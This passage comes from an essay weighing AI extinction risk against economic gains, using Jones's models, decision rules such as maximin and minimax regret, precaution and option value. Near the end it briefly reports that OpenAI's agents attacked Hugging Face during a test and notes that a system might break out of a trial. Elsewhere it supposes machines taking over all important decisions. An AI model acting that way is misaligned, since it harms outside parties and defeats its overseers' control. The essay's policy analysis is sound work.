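| Consumption | Value of a year, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
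| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times today's | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has an upper limit, and average Americans are already close to it. With a γ of 2, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better.

### When to switch AI off

In Jones's simplest model, people choose how many years to use an advanced AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might cause extinction. They should keep using it as long as

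yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of a year is measured in years of consumption. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side begins at 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so they should start. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption and the risk costs more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

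How soon that happens depends on γ. If γ is 1, it takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached about one in three. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption grows by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the left side begins at 12%, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever their γ. A change of one percentage point in the risk can reduce the time people should run the AI from 40 years to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate this. He also says the 10% growth rate deliberately favors the case for AI, since US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

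The model also favours AI by assuming that growth stops permanently once people switch AI off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for 2% growth without AI. With γ just above 1 and a 1% yearly risk, this change moves the best time to stop using AI from 37 years to 15, which reduces the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

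### The largest risk worth taking once

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. People either adopt AI permanently or never use it, and adopting it brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Wellbeing also counts for 1% less for each year it is delayed.

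For a γ of 2, the total value of the future in this model is

7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + growth rate).

The 0.02 is the 1% for waiting plus the 1% for deaths. The formula gives 325 with 2% growth and about 342 with 10% growth. AI is worth adopting if its chance of success multiplied by 342 is more than 325, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for other cases.

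| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is exactly 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

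### Why longer life matters more than unlimited wealth

If γ is 2, unlimited consumption raises the cutoff from 4.9% to only 7.1%, while halving mortality raises it to 29%. More consumption can improve each year of life only up to the ceiling, but the number of years has no such limit.

Suppose every year of life is equally good, but people discount the future by 1% a year for having to wait and face a 1% chance of dying each year. The future is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 good years to each person. Halving mortality raises that to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 25% chance of losing all 67 brings the expected value back to 50, so people could accept a risk of up to 25% for the longer life alone.

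This is the strongest argument in Jones's paper for taking large risks with AI, but it depends on medical advances that immediately halve mortality for everyone, doubling life expectancy to 200. If AI instead added only two years to life expectancy and nothing to growth, the same formula would put the largest acceptable risk at about 1% with a γ of 2.

The ceiling on the value of wealth is also open to doubt. The Forum post reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that societies keep inventing new things to buy. An unlimited fortune a thousand years ago couldn't have bought antibiotics, so the best possible year of life has improved since then. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for unlimited consumption would rise from 7.1% to about 19%. Optimists who expect AI to create new kinds of experience, rather than more of the existing ones, have a good reason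 to reject the low cutoffs.

### The same estimate with opposite verdicts

Our forecaster's estimate of 3.2% is below the cutoff for 10% growth if γ is 2, and above it if γ is 3. But comparing these figures directly understates the danger, because the cutoffs assume that AI becomes very powerful and the 3.2% includes futures in which it never does. As Jones points out, AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same futures in which it could make people much richer.

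Suppose there is a 55% chance that AI this powerful arrives by 2100, and that nearly all the extinction risk comes from it. The risk *if it arrives* is then 3.2%/0.55, or about 5.8%. This is acceptable for a γ just above 1, where the cutoff is 35%, and for a γ of 1.5, where the same formula gives a cutoff of about 10%. But it is too high for a γ of 2, where the cutoff is 4.9%. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to adopt AI if they use different values of γ. If AI also halved mortality, 5.8% would be acceptable for every γ in the table.

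These verdicts apply only to a choice between using AI and never using it. A cheap safety measure that could reduce the risk from 3% to 2% would still be worth taking, even if 3% is already below the cutoff. And a risk that is too high today doesn't justify giving up AI permanently if people can make it safer. Jones left safety spending out of this model, but in a later one, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on it was justified in most cases.

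The cutoffs also apply to a risk that people take only once. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony warns that a society that accepts a high risk at every decision will eventually be ruined. If ten generations of AI each carry a 4% risk of extinction, each risk is below the 4.9% cutoff, but the chance that at least one generation causes extinction is 34%. With a γ of 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a total risk of only 7.1%. People therefore have to limit the total risk from all the decisions.

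### Smaller gains that arrive later

Growth of 10% a year may be far too optimistic. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that an economy depends on its weakest links, the tasks that machines still can't do. For example, a computer can analyse data in seconds, but people still have to choose the question. Growth speeds up greatly only once machines can do nearly all of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises him as expecting rapid progress in AI but only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

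AI's harms could arrive before its benefits, because a system can be dangerous before it can do every task the economy depends on. A system that is superhuman only at writing software could help a criminal attack banks or a virology laboratory, even if it had hardly changed the rest of the economy.

Both changes lower the cutoff. With a γ of 2, it falls from 4.9% to 1.5% if AI raises growth only to 3%. If growth reaches 10% only after 20 years but people take the risk at the start, the cutoff is about 2.3%. Even our forecaster's lower figure of 3.2% would be too high in either case.

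Economic growth can also overstate how much people gain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects more modest gains in the near term and warns that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains. For example, a bank that replaces its helpline with a bad chatbot saves money but wastes its customers' time.

### How a cutoff of 16% becomes 0.28%

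Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit than Jones on the extinction risk people should accept. Assuming that AI raises growth to 30% a year, that the future counts for 3% less each year, and that γ is 1.5, they find that the immediate risk should be no more than 0.28%.

Most of the difference comes from the value placed on a year of life. Their formula gives life no value at a minimum level of consumption and a higher value above it. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption, instead of the six times that Jones uses. People are already so close to the ceiling that even 30% growth can hardly make them better off.

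If we keep their growth, discounting and γ but use Jones's value of life, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%. This doesn't prove that Jones is right, because his value of life comes from wages and small risks. But the 0.28% cutoff depends on valuing each year of an American's life at about $17 million, using Jones's figure for consumption.

Growiec and Prettner also question the use of γ, which describes how individuals deal with changes in their own consumption. Nobody knows whether it also describes how much risk humanity should take with its survival, so they advise treating the results with caution. Someone could reasonably be willing to take risks with their savings but be very cautious about everyone's lives.

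### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower his cutoffs. If extinction were twice as bad as the lost lives alone, the 4.9% cutoff would fall to about 2.5%.

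*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why the difference between individual deaths and extinction might matter. New births can make up for individual deaths, but not for extinction. The paper compares a selfish person, who counts only their own life, with someone who cares about a family or community that continues after them.

Suppose 1% of people die each year from ordinary causes, and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. The selfish person can expect about 91 more years, and a community whose births replace its deaths can expect 1,000. If the yearly chance of extinction rises by one percentage point, the selfish person's expected future falls to 48 years and the community's to 91. If ordinary mortality rises by one percentage point instead, the selfish person's expected future also falls to 48 years, but the community's stays at 1,000 as long as births keep up.

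For someone with wider concerns, a risk of extinction is far worse than an equal risk of individual deaths. People who already count their descendants' lives risk counting them twice if they add a separate penalty for extinction.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that, paradoxically, people who think extinction is likely have less reason to invest in the distant future, including in projects that would make it safer. With a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a benefit due in 50 years keeps 95% of its value, but with a 2% risk it keeps only 36%. The effect holds for a project such as a slow-growing forest. The two economists accept that it is much weaker for a measure that people expect to reduce the risk itself, because success would restore the value of everything that comes later.

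### How much future generations count

People who haven't been born yet can't pay for safety, so someone else has to decide how much their wellbeing counts. Economists usually do this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of future wellbeing by a fixed percentage each year. At 3%, wellbeing a century from now counts about 5% as much as wellbeing today.

Discounting the future can have disturbing results. Growiec and Prettner find that with 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and a γ of 1.5, people should accept AI that is *certain* to cause extinction, as long as extinction is at least 196 years away. With Jones's value of life, the limit would be about 63 years, when many children alive today would still be living. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject the discount rate, even if it is normal for evaluating roads and power stations.

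If AI doesn't lengthen life, a lower discount rate means people should take less risk, because the future they could lose counts for more. When Jones lowers the rate in his model, the cutoff for unlimited consumption with a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the future comes closer to counting as much as the present.

But if AI also halves mortality, the lower discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality means a larger population in every future century. At the low discount rate, the extra people far in the future are worth so much that they outweigh a 91% chance of extinction.

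Jones tested whether his result depends on endless population growth by assuming that the same number of people are born every year. If their lifespans double, the population doubles and then stays constant, which without discounting justifies a risk of up to 50%. Longer lives still justify some risk, but much less than in his original result. If births also halved, the population would stay the same, and someone who only added up years of life would see no benefit in longer lives.

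The case for risking extinction to lengthen life therefore depends on whether a larger population is better. Harsimony tried several answers, assuming AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Adding up everyone's wellbeing gave a cutoff of 52%. Giving less weight to each additional person gave 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the weight fell. These calculations are informal, but they show how much the cutoff can depend on how we value people who don't yet exist.

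### Who gains and who takes the risk

Jones's results are for an average American, and he points out that rich and poor people should view AI's risks differently. In his simple model with a γ of 2, someone with average consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so a cautious policy chosen by rich countries could impose a loss on them.

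That argument works only if the growth reaches them. Suppose AI raises consumption growth to 10% for a tenth of the population and leaves it at 2% for everyone else. If everyone starts from the same level and γ is 2, the cutoff for the whole population falls from 4.9% to 0.5%. The tenth who gain should still accept a 4.9% risk for themselves, while everyone else should accept none.

The people who decide may also bear only a small part of the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which the winner takes the whole prize and a disaster ruins both. If *I* is the cost of deploying the system, *D* each developer's loss in a disaster and *π* the probability of success, the leader will deploy when the prize exceeds

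(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Counting both developers' losses replaces *D* with 2*D*. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, a disaster would cost each developer $100 billion, and the chance of success is 90%. The leader will deploy if the prize is more than about $22 billion, but deployment benefits the two developers together only if the prize is more than about $33 billion. For a prize of $25 billion, the leader would deploy even after counting its own possible losses, although the two developers together would be worse off on average. Adding the rest of humanity's losses makes the gap between the two thresholds far larger.

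Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk, will probably make the decision. These leaders may also feel that competition forces them to go ahead. A γ estimated from ordinary people's behaviour is a poor guide to what such a group will do.

### Losses that leave people alive

In Jones's models, AI either succeeds or kills everyone, but the ceiling on the value of wealth makes smaller losses important too. With a γ of 2, halving an average American's consumption reduces the value of a year from 6 to 5, while unlimited consumption would raise it to 7. They should therefore refuse any gamble that is more likely to halve their consumption permanently than to make them infinitely rich. With a γ of 3, the loss from halving consumption is three times as large as the greatest possible gain.

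Some losses, such as machines permanently taking over every important decision, might not reduce consumption. To include such a future, we have to say how good it would be compared with one in which AI succeeds and people stay in control. If it would be half as good, a 5% chance of it counts as much as a 2.5% chance of extinction. Adding that to our forecaster's 3.2% gives 5.7%, which is above the 4.9% cutoff for a γ of 2. Someone who thinks such a future would be 90% as good would add only 0.5 percentage points, for a total of 3.7%, which is below the cutoff.

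## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The cutoffs for an acceptable risk often differed by only a few percentage points, while informed people's estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing without a reliable probability, but these rules sometimes lead to conflicting choices.

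### Can a government act on a guess?

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can only offer a personal judgement and point to a good record. They argue that extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no theory, and that no record can show skill at judging such rare events. They think the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament shows how little basis the forecasters had for them. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

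Their objection is political as well as statistical. They don't mind if researchers or companies use these forecasts, but they hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models has to justify that loss to everyone who would have used them, and a panel's median guess is not enough to do that. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

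This principle also counts against developers. A company that releases a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and it relies on the belief that the risk is negligible, which reasonable people can also reject.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the rest of the cost-benefit calculation is just as doubtful, because nobody can reliably measure the benefits that restrictions would prevent or be sure that restrictions would reduce the danger. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, agreed with that aim in a comment but asked that policies also be good on balance if the risk is high.

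Some policies can't pass both tests, as the two authors acknowledge. Releasing models openly prevents a few companies from gaining too much power and helps more people build defences. But if AI can become uncontrollable, open release could put such a system in anyone's hands. A government has to either allow open release or forbid it, and either choice could be wrong.

### What a refusal to give a number implies

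A minister who gives no estimate of the risk but allows AI development to continue has still taken a position on it, as has a government that spends nothing on preventing AI disasters. Leaving the estimate unstated makes that position harder to challenge.

Scott Alexander defends stating probabilities as numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that people who object to numbers still call events "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and that a percentage expresses the same opinion more clearly. Giving a percentage doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. Someone can give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to one they suspect is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an estimate can ask.

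Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials will treat a guess of 3% like an insurer's calculation of 3%. Alexander points out that an oil trader would do better with a good forecasting team's probabilities than with random numbers. But that team has a track record of forecasting political events, which nobody has for extinction.

The minister may also have reasons that don't depend on the size of the risk, such as a belief that the state has no right to impose restrictions. Stating a number makes it easier to see whether the decision rests on such a reason.

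### Speed or caution

Suppose a government can either allow fast development of AI or require caution. AI will turn out to be either manageable or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that fast development will cause a catastrophe. The table gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units.

| | AI is manageable | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development | +100 | −1000 |
| Cautious development | +70 | −200 |

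The table gives separate values for the two policies because a single forecast of disaster can mislead. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect the asteroid.

If the chance of danger is *p*, the expected value of speed is 100 − 1100*p* and the expected value of caution is 70 − 270*p*. They are equal when *p* is about 3.6%, and caution is better above that. A shorter way to find this threshold is

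cost of caution if AI is manageable / (that cost + benefit of caution if AI is dangerous) = 30 / (30 + 800).

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) applies the same formula to a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively.

The government only needs to know whether *p* is above 3.6%. If everyone's estimate is between 5% and 20%, they can agree on caution without settling their dispute, but not if the estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. The government could then weight each estimate and take the arithmetic mean, because expected value depends only on that mean. Equal weights on the 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration give 10.1%, which favours caution. Pooling the same estimates with the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, which favours speed.

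### Rules that need no probability

A government that can't defend any weights could use *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −1000 for speed and −200 for caution, so maximin favours caution.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. If AI is manageable, caution has a regret of 30, because it yields 70 when speed would have yielded 100. If AI is dangerous, speed has a regret of 800. Caution's largest regret is smaller, so this rule also favours caution.

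Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret. The two rules give different answers here if caution is less effective. Suppose caution still makes the outcome 30 worse if AI is manageable, but improves the dangerous case only from −1000 to −980. Maximin still favours caution, because −980 is better than −1000. Minimax regret now favours speed, because speed's largest regret is 20 and caution's is 30. The probability of danger above which caution has the higher expected value rises to 30/(30 + 20), or 60%.

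The threshold has moved from 3.6% to 60% although the danger is as likely as before. Someone who puts the danger at 3% and someone who puts it at 20% should choose different policies if caution is effective, but both should choose speed if it isn't. In that case, they don't need to agree on the probability. How well caution works therefore matters as much as how likely the danger is, but surveys of p(doom) don't measure how well caution works.

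### How a range of estimates enters

Minimax regret can also use a range of probabilities. Dominitz and Manski show that the doctor should then treat aggressively if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. In the original table, a range of 0.1% to 20% has a midpoint of about 10%, so the rule favours caution. A range of 0.1% to 4% has a midpoint of about 2%, so it favours speed.

This gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the ends of the range. Including Yampolskiy's 99% would raise the midpoint to about 50%, no matter how few experts agreed with him.

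Dominitz and Manski suggest giving each possibility a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, depending on how seriously the decision-maker takes it. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1. The decision-maker multiplies each regret by its weight before looking for the largest. If the danger is 99%, speed has an expected regret of about 792, but a weight of 0.1 reduces it to 79. That is less than the regret of 136 for a 20% danger with a weight of 1, so the 99% estimate no longer determines the result. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Dominitz and Manski say it is an open question whether decision-makers will find them useful.

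### Why no rule wins

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains why the disagreement between rules will persist. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. But once those options are removed, the best choice usually depends on facts the decision-maker doesn't know. Each rule handles that ignorance differently and has its own drawbacks.

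Maximin ignores how unlikely the worst case is. When caution is ineffective, it would require giving up 30 units in a manageable world to gain 20 in a dangerous one, even if the chance of the dangerous world were one in a million. It can also make evidence useless. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people do under the present policy and learns from a vote how many would prefer a new one. Under maximin, the planner keeps the present policy whatever the vote shows, because the new policy's worst case is always worse than the present policy.

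Minimax regret has a stranger problem: adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between two others. When caution is ineffective, the rule favours speed. Suppose a worldwide crackdown is also possible, and it scores −50 if AI is manageable and −900 if it is dangerous. This raises the best available result in a dangerous world to −900, so the largest regret is 100 for speed, 80 for caution and 150 for the crackdown. The rule now favours caution, although the scores for speed and caution have not changed.

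A planner can sometimes reduce regret by mixing options. Manski shows that if a health service doesn't know which of two treatments is better, it should give each to some of the patients under the minimax regret rule. Applied to our original table, the same calculation gives a mix of about 96% cautious AI development and 4% fast. But a bad treatment harms only the patients who receive it, while one careless laboratory might cause the whole catastrophe. Mixing may still work for smaller dangers, such as unreliable AI in schools, where one district can try a system while others wait.

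Climate economists use these rules because they often don't know which model of the climate and economy is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses expected values for uncertain quantities within each of 100 model structures, then ranks policies by their largest regret across the structures.

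Governments could divide AI's risks in a similar way. They have data on how often cyberattacks happen and how much they cost, so expected values are suitable for those risks. They could use regret for the deeper dispute over whether AI is a tool or a new kind of agent.

### What precaution requires

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before it has been proved. A mild version in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations summit, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people would reject this, but it doesn't settle which measures are worth their cost. The strongest versions prohibit an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

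*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to AI under international law. It classes extinction by AI as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, and argues that such a risk could in theory require precautionary regulation.

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Cass Sunstein objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle because they forbid every option, including regulation. Applied to advanced AI, such a version would stop a government from allowing the technology, because nobody can prove that it is safe. It would also stop the government from banning it, because AI might prevent a pandemic, so nobody can prove that the world would be safe without it. Sunstein argued that people overlook this problem because they usually think about only one of the risks.

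Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. If an activity has a catastrophic worst case and regulators can't reliably estimate its probability, they may take special measures against it, but they must consider what would be lost by taking them and what new risks they would create. He thinks the case for maximin is strongest when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. In our table, effective caution meets this condition because it gives up 30 to avoid a loss of 800. Ineffective caution doesn't, because it gives up 30 to avoid a loss of 20.

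Other versions require action once a danger passes some threshold of probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a rule of this kind for preventing suffering in AI systems that might be sentient. If we can't tell which side of the threshold a system is on, we can't apply the rule with confidence. The same problem arises with the risk of extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% and the superforecasters gave 0.38%, so a threshold of 1% would require action under the experts' estimate but not under the superforecasters'.

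Precaution can also be a response to dangers nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski represent these with an extra possibility whose consequences are only partly known. Suppose caution is ineffective and the chance of danger is 5%. Speed then has an expected value of 45 and caution 17.5, a difference of 27.5. If the government gives unforeseen events a weight of 0.1, and believes caution would be at least 300 units better in such events, caution gains at least 30, which reverses the decision.

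The argument depends on surprises being worse under fast development. That may be a fair assumption about systems unlike any that people have built before. But caution can also lead to unpleasant surprises, such as a less careful country taking the lead.

### When the worst case has no limit

So far the worst outcome has had a fixed value of −1000. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens to a cost-benefit calculation if a catastrophe could be almost arbitrarily bad. He was writing about climate change, but his argument applies to any danger whose limits are unknown.

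How much extreme events matter depends on how quickly they become rare as they get larger. Human height has a *thin-tailed* distribution, so people over 2.5 metres are very rare and nobody is 5 metres tall. Deaths in wars have a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which a few huge events can account for much of the total. Weitzman argued that ignorance fattens the tail, because limited data can't rule out that a system is much more variable than it has seemed.

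Jones's formula illustrates the result. With a γ of 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a fraction of today's. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and that each further tenfold fall is half as likely as the one before.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Loss in the value of a year | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
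| 1/10 | 1% | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 99 | 0.50 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.25% | 999 | 2.50 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.125% | 9,999 | 12.50 |

Each row adds about five times as much as the one before, so the expected loss is infinite. People should then be willing to give up nearly everything for a slight reduction in the risk. If each further fall were a hundred times less likely instead, the expected loss would be only about 0.10. Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem, and it means that the most extreme outcomes, which we know least about, can determine the result of the whole calculation.

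The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions: the tail must be fat enough, and the loss must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which they plainly don't do. Nordhaus also found that climate catastrophe in his model required several failures at once, including governments doing nothing to reduce emissions. If people can notice a danger and respond in time, the worst outcomes become less likely.

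Limiting the possible loss makes the expected loss finite. If nothing is worse than being dead, nobody in Jones's model can lose more than 6, the value of a year of life today. The chances in the table, continued indefinitely, add up to 2%, so the expected loss is at most 0.12. To remove the whole risk, people should give up no more than about a tenth of their consumption, which is a lot but far from all of it.

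Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is. The same is true for AI. Someone who counts only living people can set the limit at 8 billion deaths, but someone who also counts everyone who might ever live, or who fears futures worse than extinction, will set it much higher.

### Pascal's mugging

Even a very unlikely outcome can dominate a decision if it would be good or bad enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. They think similar reasoning leads some people to treat preventing extinction by AI as society's top priority.

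The problem also arises with finite rewards, in a case that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and called Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's later retelling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Suppose the wallet contains £100 and Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his word is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The mugger promises him happiness worth a quintillion pounds (10¹⁸). The promise has an expected value of £1,000, so Pascal should hand over the wallet. The mugger can offset any lower probability Pascal assigns by promising a larger reward.

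Philosophers have suggested several solutions. Pascal could put a limit on how valuable any reward can be. He could treat larger promises as proportionately less credible, since fewer people could keep them. Or he could ignore probabilities below some cutoff, though many risks below the cutoff may add up to a large one. None of these has general support.

An estimate of several percent is too high to be a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of enormous stakes dominates the decision. People reasonably insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 3% in any year. A 3% chance of losing the 8 billion people alive today means 240 million expected deaths, so the argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy. They object that nobody has good grounds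 for the 1%, which is a different problem from the probability being tiny.

The mugging can return when someone argues for a particular action. Suppose a charity claims that a donation would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, and that 10¹⁶ future lives depend on it. The donation would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, but only 0.008 if we count just the people alive today. A donor should be suspicious of a case that depends on counting future lives, especially since no study could detect such a small reduction in risk. The case for a programme that plausibly cuts the risk from 3% to 2% doesn't depend on those lives.

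### People who die waiting

Precaution can also lead to deaths. Suppose AI would make possible treatments that save 500,000 people a year, and a safety rule delays them by two years. A million people who would have lived die. They die of ordinary diseases, so nobody blames the rule, whereas the victims of a dangerous AI system would be in the news. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious. Economists have made this argument about slow drug approvals since the 1970s. Studies of false alarms rarely count the deaths caused by delay.

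The best answer is to count those deaths against caution and compare them with what caution achieves. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, a delay that leads to a million deaths still saves more lives on average than it loses if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Extinction would also permanently end the treatments that a delay only postpones.

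That answer has limits, because the loss is permanent for people who die waiting for the treatments. The required reduction in risk also grows with the delay, reaching 0.125 percentage points after 20 years. Supporters of a delay need evidence that it would reduce the risk by that much. If it has no effect, or if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, the million deaths would occur without any reduction in risk.

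Governments can delay fewer of AI's benefits by restricting only the systems that create the danger. A rule for agents that can break into computers doesn't have to delay a program that reads medical scans. But governments won't always be able to separate dangerous systems from useful ones, because the same general-purpose model may be able to design drugs and attack hospitals' computers.

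## Deciding whether to proceed, wait or pay for safety

A government can release a powerful AI system, forbid it, wait to learn more, or go ahead and pay to reduce the danger. Waiting makes sense only if people learn enough in the meantime to make up for what they lose.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a system will be in use for two periods. If it is safe, it brings gains of 10 in each. If it is harmful, it does 200 units of damage that nobody can undo. With a chance *p* of harm, deploying it now has an expected value of

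20(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 20 − 220*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 9.1%. A simple cost-benefit test would approve the system at a risk of 6%.

Now suppose that tests during the first period would show whether the system is safe. A government that waits gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but deploys the system only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*). This exceeds the value of deploying now when *p* is above 4.8%. At a risk of 6%, deploying now is worth 6.8 and waiting is worth 9.4. The difference of 2.6 is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from keeping the choice open until the government knows more.

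The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about whether to preserve a natural area or develop it. Preserving the area leaves the option of developing it later, but development can't be undone. An irreversible choice therefore needs more than a positive expected value to justify it, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

Option value can also help a new technology. If the risk is 20%, deploying now would lose 24 on average, so a government that had to decide today would refuse. But waiting for the tests is worth 8, because there is an 80% chance that they will clear the system.

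If we learn nothing by waiting, we only lose the first period's gains, and the threshold returns to 9.1%. Imperfect tests fall in between. If they pass every safe system and catch 80% of harmful ones, waiting is the best choice for risks between 5.9% and 20%. If they catch only half of the harmful systems, waiting is never the best choice. Deploying now is better when the initial risk is below 9.1%, and above that even a system that had passed would be too dangerous. Someone who wants to delay AI for more research should therefore be able to say what they might learn and how it would change the decision.

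### Starting small

Some harms appear only when people use a system. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this problem in a 2024 paper. Jones cites it for showing that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits if its harms are irreversible. In the model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they might do will adopt it too quickly.

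Suppose that in the two-period example the government can learn whether the system is harmful only by using it, and first tries it in a tenth of the economy. A harmful system then causes a loss of 20 instead of 200, and the trial is worth running if the chance that the system is harmful is no more than 35%.

A small trial limits the damage only if damage grows in proportion to use. A faulty loan-approval program harms only the applicants it assesses, so a bank can contain the harm by trying it in one branch. But a system that can break out of a test may carry its full risk even in a small trial. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, before they were in general use.

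### Surgery for a fatal condition

Waiting also means more deaths if AI would save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he expects a superintelligence with the right goals could prevent most of those deaths. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

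These people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if

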